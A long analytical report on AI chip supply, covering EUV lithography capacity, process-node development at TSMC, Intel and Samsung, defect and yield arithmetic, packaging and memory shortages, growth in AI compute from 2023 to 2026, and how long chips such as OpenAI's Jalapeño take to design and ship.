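Upgrading existing machines could add a lot of capacity because there are so many of them. By the end of 2026 there should be roughly 340 standard EUV machines in use. Making them all 10% faster would add as much capacity as 34 new ones, or 40% of ASML's planned output for 2027.

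A brighter light source would let each machine process more wafers, since more light means a shorter exposure. Patel says ASML's suppliers are working to raise source power from 500 watts to 1,000. That wouldn't double output, because the stages still need time to move and stronger light heats the mirrors. The fab also has to stop a machine to upgrade it, losing production when customers want every wafer. And faster lithography doesn't raise the fab's output if wafers then have to wait for the etching machines.

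### How long High-NA took

High-NA EUV is the best recent example of how slowly a new kind of lithography machine reaches production. NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for standard EUV machines, so they can print finer lines and should be able to print in one exposure some layers that would otherwise need two or three.

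Intel and ASML finished integrating the first commercial High-NA machine at Intel's site in Oregon in 2024. In July 2026, Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume processor made partly with High-NA, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel used High-NA for only some layers of some of the processors, and it could print the same layers on its standard EUV machines.

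ASML said in October 2025 that larger shipments of High-NA machines would come only from 2028, according to Statement Dog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Samsung plans to use High-NA for memory production that year. Bits&Chips reported in September 2026 that TSMC, which had called the machines too expensive, was embracing them. If ASML's schedule holds, High-NA will have taken about four years to get from the first commercial machine to substantial volume, not counting earlier development.

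Standard EUV took longer. Patel says ASML had it working in some form in the early 2010s and then needed another five to seven years to make it accurate and reliable enough for mass production. Unlike a completely new technology, High-NA could reuse much of that experience.

### Making advanced chips without EUV

Chipmakers can print fairly fine patterns with DUV through multi-patterning, which splits one layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way. The extra steps lengthen cycle time, and each extra pattern adds a chance of misalignment.

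Patel's interviewer asked him why chipmakers shouldn't go back to 7 nm when EUV machines run short, pointing out that Nvidia's B100 does only about three times as many 16-bit calculations per second as the 7 nm A100. Some of that gain came from better design, which Nvidia could reuse on the older process.

Patel thought the comparison made old processes look better than they are. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. If each chip does less, the model has to be spread over more of them, and more of the data has to move between chips. He accepted that companies might build such chips anyway if they were desperate for computing power. This option sets a minimum for supply, but the chips would be expensive and use a lot of electricity.

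China already faces this choice. Export controls stop ASML from selling its EUV machines and its best DUV machines there. ASML can still sell less capable DUV machines to Chinese customers, who account for about 20% of its sales. China makes 7 and 14 nm chips without EUV, but according to Patel, all of that production still depends on ASML's DUV machines.

China is trying to end that dependence. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese firms still had no working immersion DUV machine of their own in October 2025. Several Chinese teams were also working on EUV and X-ray machines. Patel expects China to have fully domestic DUV by 2030 and guesses that it might then make around 100 machines a year, though he calls the number a shot in the dark. He also expects working Chinese EUV machines by 2030, but not many. That fits with the years ASML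 needed to get from a working machine to a useful one.

China already has much less AI computing power than the US. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

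Both problems are what you would expect from a chip industry without EUV. But two sites aren't enough to tell how much of the gap is due to lithography. A shortage of memory would also leave Huawei with fewer chips, and one site is weak evidence of China's total.

### New rivals in lithography

Two American start-ups want to change how chipmakers produce the light for lithography. One of them, xLight, is developing a free-electron laser, a kind of particle accelerator, that would stand outside the fab and supply up to 20 EUV machines with light. It would replace only the tin-droplet source in each machine, so chipmakers would still need the mirrors and stages from ASML. If it works, it could make the machines run somewhat faster. In October 2025 xLight was building its first prototype and had not yet exposed a wafer.

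Substrate has built a machine that prints with X-rays, and plans to use such machines in its own fabs instead of selling them. It claims a resolution equal to a High-NA machine's and says it can halve the cost of an advanced wafer. Patel and colleagues estimate the machine's price at about $40 million, roughly a tenth of a High-NA machine's. If that is right, and if Substrate can build its machines in quantity, ASML's output would no longer be a hard limit.

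Those conditions are very uncertain. The sample images that Patel and colleagues saw were promising, but Substrate's stated alignment error of up to 1.6 nanometres is worse than the roughly 0.9 nanometres that ASML achieves across different machines. Patel and colleagues' cost model gives a saving of 25% under favourable assumptions, half the saving Substrate claims. They may also be biased, since their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although they say the people who did the technical analysis had no access to Substrate's confidential information.

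Even if everything goes well, Patel and colleagues expect Substrate to need two years to develop a manufacturing process that customers can design for, a third year for those customers to design their chips, and a fourth to reach volume production. Counting from October 2025, that would be late 2029. If ASML's output reaches 110 EUV machines a year in 2028 and stays there, chipmakers will have well over 600 of them by then.

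## How long does a new manufacturing process take to develop?

Substrate's four-year plan would be quick even for TSMC. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that developing a technology such as A14, building capacity for it and ramping it up "now takes five to seven years". A14 is the process node after N2, which is the newest node TSMC makes in volume.

Wei gave less exact figures elsewhere on the same call, including "more than five years" and "about five years". The history of N2 is a better guide and suggests that the upper end of his range is realistic.

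### What a process node is

Node names once roughly matched a real dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off), but they stopped doing so decades ago. On a "2 nanometre" chip, neighbouring gates are more than 40 nanometres apart. The name A14, short for 14 ångströms (1.4 nanometres), isn't a measurement either.

A node combines a type of transistor, a long recipe for making it and wiring it up, and a set of rules that chip designers must follow. From N7 to N3, TSMC used transistors in which current flows through an upright fin, with the gate on three sides. N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal nanosheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This gives the gate better control over the current, so less leaks when the transistor is off.

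Each node also has variants, which take much less time to develop. A13, a variant of A14, shrinks the layout to 97% of its width and height, which saves about 6% of the area. Existing A14 designs can move to it easily. TSMC has scheduled A13 for 2029, a year after A14.

### From research to volume production

Research on a new process starts long before the node has a name. Wei said in 2022 that TSMC had been working on nanosheets for more than 15 years. By then, the company had scheduled its nanosheet node, N2, for 2025 (TSMC 2022).

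Development begins when engineers put together a complete baseline recipe. They then try to raise the yield and speed up the transistors and wiring, and they check that the chips last. Some of these checks take a fixed amount of time. A standard reliability test, for instance, runs chips at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The next stage is risk production, in which the fab makes customers' chips before it has fully proven the process. The customers accept the risk that many of the chips won't work. Volume production usually follows about a year later.

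The dates for N2 come from TSMC, with two exceptions. The fab dates come from a timeline on SemiWiki, and the risk production date comes from AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, where Wei gave it in advance.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | TSMC starts research and development on N2 and, in November, planning for the first N2 fab |
| October 2022 | Construction starts on fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung |
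| March 2024 | Tool installation starts in Hsinchu |
| November 2024 | Tool installation starts in Kaohsiung |
| End of 2024 | Planned start of risk production |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Volume production starts at both sites |
| Second quarter of 2026 | N2 brings in 3% of wafer revenue |
| Third quarter of 2026 | N2 brings in 8% of wafer revenue |

TSMC took roughly six to seven years to bring N2 from the start of development to volume production, and output had barely begun to increase. N2's share of wafers is probably even smaller than its share of revenue, because wafers on the newest node cost more. TSMC expects to more than double its capacity for N2 and its variants in 2027, according to 张.

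The previous node, N3, took years to ramp up. It entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2022, but Wei expected it to bring in only a mid-single-digit percentage of wafer revenue in 2023, as Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Targets N2 Production For 2025* (2023) reported. By 2025 its share of wafer revenue was 24%, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

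Fab construction probably didn't delay N2. The first fab, in Hsinchu, began installing tools 19 to 21 months before volume production, while the Kaohsiung fab began only 11 to 13 months before. If Hsinchu could have matched Kaohsiung's pace, it had its tools well before the process was ready.

TSMC develops several nodes at once. In 2019 it was making trial chips on its 5 nm process, developing its 3 nm process and beginning work on 2 nm, according to its annual report for that year. This overlap lets TSMC release a node every two or three years, even though each takes six years or more to develop. N7 entered volume production in the second quarter of 2018, N5 two years later, N3 about two and a half years after that, and N2 after another three.

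A14 was in development by 2024, when TSMC reported work on its baseline recipe and yield. TSMC plans risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, and the 2028 date hasn't changed since the company unveiled the process in April 2025. TSMC met the N2 date it had set more than three years earlier, so the A14 schedule deserves some trust. A14 also doesn't depend on High-NA EUV, which TSMC plans to adopt in 2030.

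Suppose again that AI progress suddenly made computing power far more valuable in January 2027. If chipmakers started developing an entirely new process that month, it would reach high-volume production between early 2032 and early 2034 by Wei's figures. Until then, gains from new processes would have to come from A14, its variants and other processes already in development.

### Intel and Samsung

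Intel announced its 18A process, the closest American rival to TSMC's N2, in 2021. It started volume production in late 2025, at about the same time as TSMC, but was still struggling with yield well into 2026.

In June, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, admitted that the company had caused some of the delay by attempting too large a step, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). He said Intel had since focused first on stabilizing performance, then on improving yield month by month.

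Intel introduced two big changes together in 18A: a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel, and power wires on the back of the wafer. TSMC is introducing them separately, which makes it easier to find out which change caused a fault. N2 has the new transistor, and a variant called A16 adds the power wires. *TSMC 2nm Update* (Shilov, 2024) reported that TSMC had planned to add the wires in N2P, an earlier variant, but dropped the idea.

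By July 2026, Intel had reportedly fixed large differences in yield between 18A wafers (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). In October, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) described a large fall in manufacturing costs, although work for outside customers was still unfinished. So 18A was still improving about a year after volume production began.

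Intel's next process, 14A, seems to be going better. Zinsner said its defects were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm, which dates from the early 2010s (Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*). Intel has a reason to advertise this because it wants to win customers from TSMC. It plans to start ramping 14A to high volume in 2028, the same year TSMC's A14 is due.

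Start dates alone can mislead, because a company can truthfully announce production long before it can make many good chips at a price customers will pay. Samsung began making 3 nm chips with nanosheet-type transistors in mid-2022, more than three years before TSMC's N2. Yet TSMC's rivals had a "next to zero" share of the contract market for 3 nm chips, according to *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026).

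### How engineers raise the yield

Yield learning mostly consists of tracing each failure back to the step that caused it. A change that fixes one problem can cause another, so engineers often need to see the result of one change before they know what to try next.

A full run through the manufacturing process takes 10 to 20 weeks, so engineers try to fit more than one experiment into it by treating wafers in the same batch differently. They can also run only the steps they want to study. But some faults appear only in a complete working circuit, and finding those takes a full run.

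Suppose each round removed 20% of the remaining defects. Getting from 0.2 defects per square centimetre to about 0.05 would then take six rounds, or 60 to 120 weeks. At 40% per round, it would take three rounds, or 30 to 60 weeks. Better diagnosis could therefore save a lot of time, even if wafers moved through the fab no faster.

This is also why TSMC starts production on its newest node in Taiwan. Wei said a fast ramp needs "tight integration with R&D operations", meaning the people who developed the process have to work closely with the people running it.

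TSMC has become very good at reducing defects in new processes. Its N7 process had only 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began, according to AnandTech's *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm*. Two quarters before mass production, N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 or N7 had at the same stage, despite its new transistor design, according to TSMC data in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*.

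### Why large chips need a cleaner process

A simple formula relates defects to yield:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Y is the share of chips that work, A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A × D is the average number of defects per chip. If defects land at random and any one ruins a chip, exp(−A·D) is the probability that a chip has none.

AI processors can be about 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area an EUV machine can print in one exposure. About 65 chips that size fit on a wafer. A phone processor is nearer to 1 square centimetre.

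| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Working 8 cm² chips per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 44 |

A process that is good enough for phones can therefore work badly for large AI chips. This helps explain why phone chips usually move to a new node first. AI chips moved to 3 nm only about three years after N3 entered volume production. The wait may be shorter for N2, since TSMC already reports strong demand for it from AI customers.

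The formula also gives a rough idea of how much A14 still has to improve. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield of nearly 90% on a 256-megabit test memory, which probably covers only about 7 square millimetres. A 90% yield on that area implies about 1.5 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate almost no 8 cm² chip would be free of defects. This is only a guess at the true defect rate, because test memories can fail for other reasons and may have spare cells that hide some faults. TSMC has until 2028 to lower the defect rate.

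In practice, more AI chips are usable than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on one chip and leave others with none. Designers also build in spare parts. Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing blocks, but its main version uses only 132, so a chip with a few broken blocks can still be sold. On-chip memory has spare rows for the same reason.

If 6 of the chip's 8 square centimetres consisted of parts with enough spares, only a defect in the other 2 would ruin the chip, and the yields in the table would rise from 20%, 45% and 67% to 67%, 82% and 90%. Cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.05 per square centimetre would then increase the number of working chips by about a third, whereas without spares it would more than triple the number. AI companies that design chips this way can use a new process earlier, but they gain less as it matures.

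Another option is to split a large processor into smaller chips and join them in the package. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 4 cm² chips work, and the manufacturer can throw away the bad ones before joining the rest. *What Will the Next Node Offer Us* (Wong, 2019), a talk for TSMC, presented this as a way to make a whole system cheaper. The packaging costs more, and data moves less easily between chips than within one.

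### What a new node delivers

Chips made with A14 should run 10 to 15% faster than N2 chips at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. A14 should also fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. N2 offered the same speed and power gains over N3E, an improved version of N3, and fit about 15% more circuitry into the same area.

The increase in transistor density from N2 to A14 is small by historical standards. Under Moore's Law, the industry's old rule of thumb, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. A company that missed a node could end up with half as many transistors as its competitors in the same area, whereas one that stays on N2 when A14 arrives will have about 17% fewer.

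If a designer used A14 only to fit in 20% more circuits at the same speed, performance per wafer would rise by a factor of 1.2. If the circuits also ran 10 to 15% faster, the factor would be 1.3 to 1.4, but each chip would use about 20% more power. These gains work out to 8 to 14% a year over the roughly two and a half years between N2 and A14.

AI hardware has been improving much faster than that. At the recent rate of 49% a year, price-performance would grow by a factor of 2.7 over the same two and a half years. Even if wafer prices stayed the same, the move to A14 would account for only about a fifth to a third of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Wafer prices will probably rise, since TSMC says N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than N3, and A14 will cost more still. Most of the improvement has to come from other sources, including better designs on the same process.

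A new node matters more to a company that is short of electricity. A processor that uses 25 to 30% less power for the same work does 33 to 43% more computing per watt. The gain for a whole data centre would be smaller, because memory, networking and cooling use power too.

Waiting for the next node therefore means losing less performance than it once did. That makes rapid hardware progress without new processes more plausible, but it also means faster process development would add less. If manufacturers brought out nodes with improvements of this size twice as often, new nodes would raise performance per wafer by about 16 to 29% a year, still well below the recent growth in price-performance.

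## How did chip supply respond to the AI demand surge of 2023 to 2026?

Chipmakers sold far more AI computing power during the surge without making many more wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These rates imply that quarterly sales of AI computing power were around 60 times as large in mid-2026 as at the start of 2023.

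TSMC's total wafer capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. At 7% a year, it would have grown by only about a quarter over the same period. Most of the extra computing power came from AI companies taking a larger share of the wafers and from better chips.

Demand grew even faster than supply. In March 2026, Patel said some AI companies were signing two- and three-year contracts to rent Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, for as much as $2.40 an hour. He would have expected the price to fall from $2 in 2024 to about $1 if newer chips had been plentiful.

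### Packaging grew fastest

CoWoS connects the processor and its memory through a thin layer of silicon. TSMC makes these layers on wafers, so the industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers too.

TSMC expects this capacity to grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, compared with 25% a year for N3 and N5 wafers combined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026). The only recent output figure is market talk of at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). The earlier rows of the table are estimates, calculated backwards from that figure by assuming the same growth rate every year.

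| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | CoWoS capacity (2022 = 1) | N3 and N5 capacity (2022 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 11,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 19,000 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 34,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 62,000 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 111,000 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 18.9 | 3.1 |

Packaging could grow this fast mainly because it is much simpler than making the chips. Its tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen, which is about half the wait for an EUV machine. TSMC can also reuse buildings. It turned a former display factory in Tainan into a packaging plant that should exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, more than a third of the estimated total for that year.

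Packaging is cheaper too. In 2026 TSMC is spending 10 to 20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, masks and a few other items, and 70 to 80% on advanced processes. Packaging capacity also started from a small base. By the table's estimates, TSMC needed only about 8,000 extra wafers a month to expand it by 80% in 2023, but will need 89,000 to do so again in 2027.

Despite this growth, Wei said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was still so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more processor wafers. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022, so a 10.5-fold increase in CoWoS capacity would only just have kept up.

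Additional packaging tools also take months to arrive. In July, toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them. A tool ordered in August would arrive in March 2027 at the earliest, and technicians would then have to install it.

### Memory became much more expensive

HBM uses DRAM, the same basic kind of memory used in phones and PCs. By the figures Patel used for his EUV estimate, DRAM accounts for nearly three-quarters of the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin AI chips.

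Memory makers raised prices sharply in response to the shortage. In March, Patel expected them to double or triple their prices again. TSMC has been far more restrained. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC will raise prices by up to 10% at the start of 2027. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's gross margin was 68%.

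Those prices show how little extra memory the industry could make in the short run. A company with an 86% margin spends $14 to make memory it sells for $100. At a third of that price, its margin would still be 58%, so it has a strong reason to make more if it can.

If memory makers started building new fabs in late 2025, when memory was already very scarce, and took as long as TSMC does, the fabs would open between late 2027 and late 2028 and reach full output one to two years later. Fabs already under construction would open sooner. In March, Nvidia was negotiating three-year contracts with memory makers, which should make memory makers more willing to build.

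Expensive memory has also helped AI companies get processors. Phone and PC makers need DRAM, so they must raise prices or accept lower profits. Patel thought Apple might therefore sell fewer phones and need fewer wafers from TSMC. But AI companies can use the wafers Apple gives up only if they can also get memory for the processors.

### More AI chips from the same fabs

TSMC now earns a larger share of its revenue from AI and a smaller share from phones. It counts AI accelerators under high-performance computing (HPC), which also includes processors for PCs and servers. HPC's share of revenue rose from about 62% in the first quarter of 2026 to 66% in the second and 68% in the third. Smartphones' share fell from about 26% to 21% over the same period. The first-quarter figures are calculated from the growth rates TSMC gave for the second quarter, and the third-quarter figures come from 张.

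Phone makers also free up capacity on older processes when they move to newer ones. Apple used most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025, according to Patel, but is now moving to 2 nm. Nvidia is taking over much of the 3 nm capacity and should have more than 70% of it by 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted by Patel's interviewer.

Patel argues that this source of wafers is nearly exhausted. Phones and PCs used to account for most of the chip industry, but Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

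The revenue figures suggest that he exaggerates only slightly. If TSMC stopped making phone chips and gave all that capacity to HPC, HPC's share of revenue would rise from 68% to 89%, a relative increase of about 30%. The number of AI accelerator wafers has grown by about 82% a year since 2022, so the added capacity would sustain that growth for less than six months. If accelerators make up only half of HPC revenue, it would sustain the growth for almost ten months.

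Revenue may somewhat understate the real reserve of wafers. Patel says TSMC earns higher margins on HPC than on phone chips, so phones probably use a larger share of its wafers than of its revenue. AI companies could also take wafers from other HPC products, but many of those are the ordinary server processors that AI agents need. Patel says TSMC prefers to give Amazon wafers for server processors rather than AI chips, because it expects demand for the processors to be steadier.

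TSMC is also converting 5 nm production lines to 3 nm. Conversion is fairly cheap because the newer process can reuse 85 to 90% of the tools, and the largest sites for both are in the same complex in Tainan. Chips from each 3 nm wafer can do more computing, but conversion adds few wafers overall because each converted line stops making 5 nm ones. TSMC can't convert every line while it still has to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a version of the 5 nm process.

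A third source is higher throughput. TSMC uses scheduling software and studies machine records to reduce idle time, and it cleans machines only when necessary. It also shares production among its N7, N5 and N3 lines, so that a line with spare capacity can take work from a full one. TSMC hasn't said how many wafers it gains this way.

Together, these methods may have increased 3 nm output substantially. If wafer revenue grew in line with TSMC's total revenue, 3 nm revenue rose by about 29% in the third quarter of 2026, while 5 nm revenue stayed flat. None of the extra 3 nm fabs in Tainan, Arizona or Japan had opened yet. Some of the increase may have come from prices or the timing of deliveries, but the whole increase is hard to explain without more 3 nm wafers.

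### Why computing power grew so much faster than wafer capacity

Growth in AI computing power can be split into three factors:

growth in computing power sold = growth in all wafers × growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in computing power per AI wafer

The table assumes that TSMC's total capacity grows by 7% a year. Dividing TSMC's 11-fold increase in AI wafers over four years by the capacity growth over the same period gives the growth in AI's share. The last factor is what remains of Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold growth after dividing out the other two.

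| Factor | Growth per year | Part of total growth (logarithmic scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of TSMC's wafers | 1.07 times | 7% |
| AI's share of those wafers | 1.70 times | 58% |
| Computing power per AI wafer | 1.37 times | 34% |
| Computing power sold | 2.5 times | 100% |

These numbers are rough because the increase in AI wafers covers 2022 to 2026, whereas Epoch AI's 2.5-fold rate starts in 2024 and includes some chips that TSMC doesn't make, such as Huawei's. If AI wafers have grown by only 60% a year since 2024, computing power per wafer must have grown 1.56-fold a year, and better chips would account for about half the total growth.

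Better chips spread quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Nvidia's newer B300 already brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%.

TSMC's total capacity figure also makes its expansion look slower than it is, because the figure includes many older fabs that make cheap chips for cars and household electronics, where TSMC has had little reason to expand. Capacity for N3 and N5 has grown much faster, at 25% a year, and TSMC plans to put most of its future growth into advanced processes.

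AI's share of wafers can't keep growing by 70% a year. If Nvidia has 70% of 3 nm capacity in 2027, AI's share of that capacity can then grow by at most a factor of 1.4. If AI's share stopped growing while advanced capacity grew by 25% a year and computing power per wafer by 37%, the computing power sold would grow about 1.7-fold a year. It would double every 15 or 16 months instead of every nine.

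Growth will probably stay above that rate for a while. Wei said in July that TSMC's earlier growth figures for its advanced processes, including the 25%, were already too low. TSMC also expects to more than double N2 capacity in 2027.

Sales don't yet clearly show this slowdown. Growth fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, but the 2023 figure was unusual because it included Nvidia's first big wave of H100 sales. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips begin, since Nvidia had recorded none by July.

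TSMC's warning in October that supply would be even tighter in 2027 is consistent with this fast growth, because a shortage gets worse whenever demand grows faster than supply. For example, if the supply of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold in 2027 and demand tripled, the shortage would be worse than in 2026.

### How much of the shortage came from caution?

Some of the shortage stems from TSMC's delay in raising its spending rather than from the time it takes to build a fab. According to Patel's interviewer, TSMC spent about $30 billion on new capacity in both 2023 and 2024, the first two years of the AI boom, and $40 billion in 2025. It plans to spend $60 to $64 billion in 2026, although Wei says part of the latest increase reflects more expensive tools.

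TSMC has also more than doubled its pace of construction. It used to build or convert an average of four fab phases (sections of a large fab) a year, but in 2025 and 2026 it has been doing nine a year. It could probably have built faster before then if it had wanted to.

But like ASML's suppliers, TSMC was wary of another bust. Wei discounts his customers' forecasts because, although each company believes its own figures, "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, several AI companies may be planning to win the same users. TSMC has also sent staff to check whether American data centres will have buildings and electricity ready for its chips.

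Asian chip stocks fell sharply around TSMC's October results, as investors reasonably worried that AI companies might slow down or run out of money. TSMC's forecast was still optimistic. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported in the spring that supply would probably stay tight for three years, and TSMC CEO C.C. Wei said in July that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

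Customers can reduce this caution by taking on some of the risk. Nvidia ordered its wafers earlier than Google and Amazon did, under contracts it couldn't cancel, and may have paid deposits. Google realised late in 2025 that it needed many more TPUs. According to Patel, TSMC said it was sold out and could offer Google perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026.

Even without this caution, supply would have lagged demand. If TSMC had sped up construction at the start of 2023 instead of 2025, the first extra fabs would have opened in 2025 or 2026 and reached full output between 2026 and 2028. Today's shortage would be milder, but most of the extra output would still be to come.

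The delay also makes companies more cautious. Because a fab takes years to build, TSMC has to bet billions of dollars on what AI companies will want near the end of the decade.

TSMC and its competitors are now much less cautious, which puts more pressure on toolmakers. On a call in July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it planned so far ahead with its suppliers. But Wei said on the same call that there weren't enough machines for testing chips.

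By October TSMC was calling equipment supply tight. Its Arizona fab was still slightly ahead of schedule and it left its 2026 spending plan unchanged, so the shortage of tools hadn't visibly slowed it. But ASML said the same month that it couldn't fully meet demand for its machines in 2027 or 2028. If other toolmakers are in the same position, TSMC may soon be unable to build faster.

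## How quickly can a new AI chip be designed and shipped in volume?

A better chip design doesn't need new tools, because TSMC can make it on lines it already runs. But a typical AI chip still probably takes two to three years from the start of design to the first shipments, and several more months to reach high volume. OpenAI designed its first chip unusually fast, and it will still have taken about two years if the first systems start running at the end of 2026 as planned.

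### Where the time goes

The design work has four parts: architecture (the overall plan of computing units, memory and connections), logic, verification (checking the logic by simulation) and physical layout. After tape-out, the fab makes a small number of chips, known as first silicon. Engineers test these and, if they find a serious fault, correct the design and send it back to the fab, which is known as a respin. The chip also has to pass qualification, a set of reliability tests, before production can ramp up.

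| Stage | Rough duration | What can overlap with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture, logic, verification and layout | 18 to 24 months, or 9 at the fastest | Verification runs alongside the logic design and layout |
| First silicon | 2 to 6 months after tape-out | Engineers write software and build test systems |
| Debugging and qualification | A few months | The first production wafers, if the company accepts the risk |
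| Each respin, if needed | 3 to 6 months | Testing of the faulty version continues |
| First production run | 4 to 6 months | The last qualification tests |
| Ramp to high volume | 2 to 4 quarters | Design of the next generations |

The usual design time is only a rule of thumb, taken from 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. The later rows are estimates based on the manufacturing times given earlier and the dates of recent launches.

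Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. Engineers spend so long on it because a mistake costs far more to fix after tape-out than before.

Turning a blank wafer into a finished accelerator takes four to six months, and a new chip normally goes through the fab at least twice, first for samples and then for the chips that customers buy. At ordinary speed, two runs take 8 to 12 months, plus time in between to test the samples. Rush lots shorten the first run. A company can also start the second run before it has finished testing, but it may then have to scrap the wafers.

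Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits this estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that the company had taped out the Rubin processor and its companion chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* that shipments began a year later.

### Most chips need more than one attempt

In a Siemens EDA survey, 5% of people working on chip projects reported success with first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to the article *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. The historical rate was about 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

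The low rate is more certain than the long decline. The survey had 320 participants on such projects, so 5% is only about 16 people, and Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024. The survey also covers many kinds of chips besides AI accelerators.

Experience seems to help companies get a chip right on the first attempt. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes an especially sharp decline in first-attempt success among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including cloud providers. By contrast, 新智元 reports that several of the Google TPU projects Richard Ho worked on before leading OpenAI's hardware team succeeded on the first attempt.

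Some respins need only part of the fabrication process. Fabs often hold back some wafers after building the transistors but before adding the wiring. If the fix affects only the wiring, the fab can finish those wafers with new masks and save weeks.

### OpenAI's nine-month design

In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an accelerator it designed with Broadcom to run AI models. TSMC makes the chip on its existing 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI (2026) says the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with help from its own AI models. It believes this is a record for such an advanced custom chip.

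OpenAI's nine-month count seems to leave out some of the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, gives about 16 months from the first hiring for the team to tape-out and dates the start of design to mid-2024. These dates suggest that OpenAI taped out the chip around autumn 2025 and that the nine months began early that year. But in early 2025 TechSpot described a 40-person team that was already within months of sending a design to TSMC. Either OpenAI taped out the chip earlier than the SemiAnalysis dates imply, or the nine months cover only a later version of the design.

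OpenAI also had an experienced partner. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom, which had spent years on similar chips and a decade on packaging. A company without such a partner would probably need longer.

The pace after tape-out looks more ordinary. OpenAI had samples running in its lab by June 2026. In August it was still qualifying the chip for production, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It plans to start deploying the chip by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that large volumes will come in 2027.

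If tape-out was in October 2025, the first deployment will come about 14 months later. The whole project will then have taken 23 months by OpenAI's count, and designing the chip instantly would have saved only nine of them.

The delay also means Jalapeño will face newer competitors. In OpenAI's tests, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. But Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer comparison, and it was already starting to ship when OpenAI published those results.

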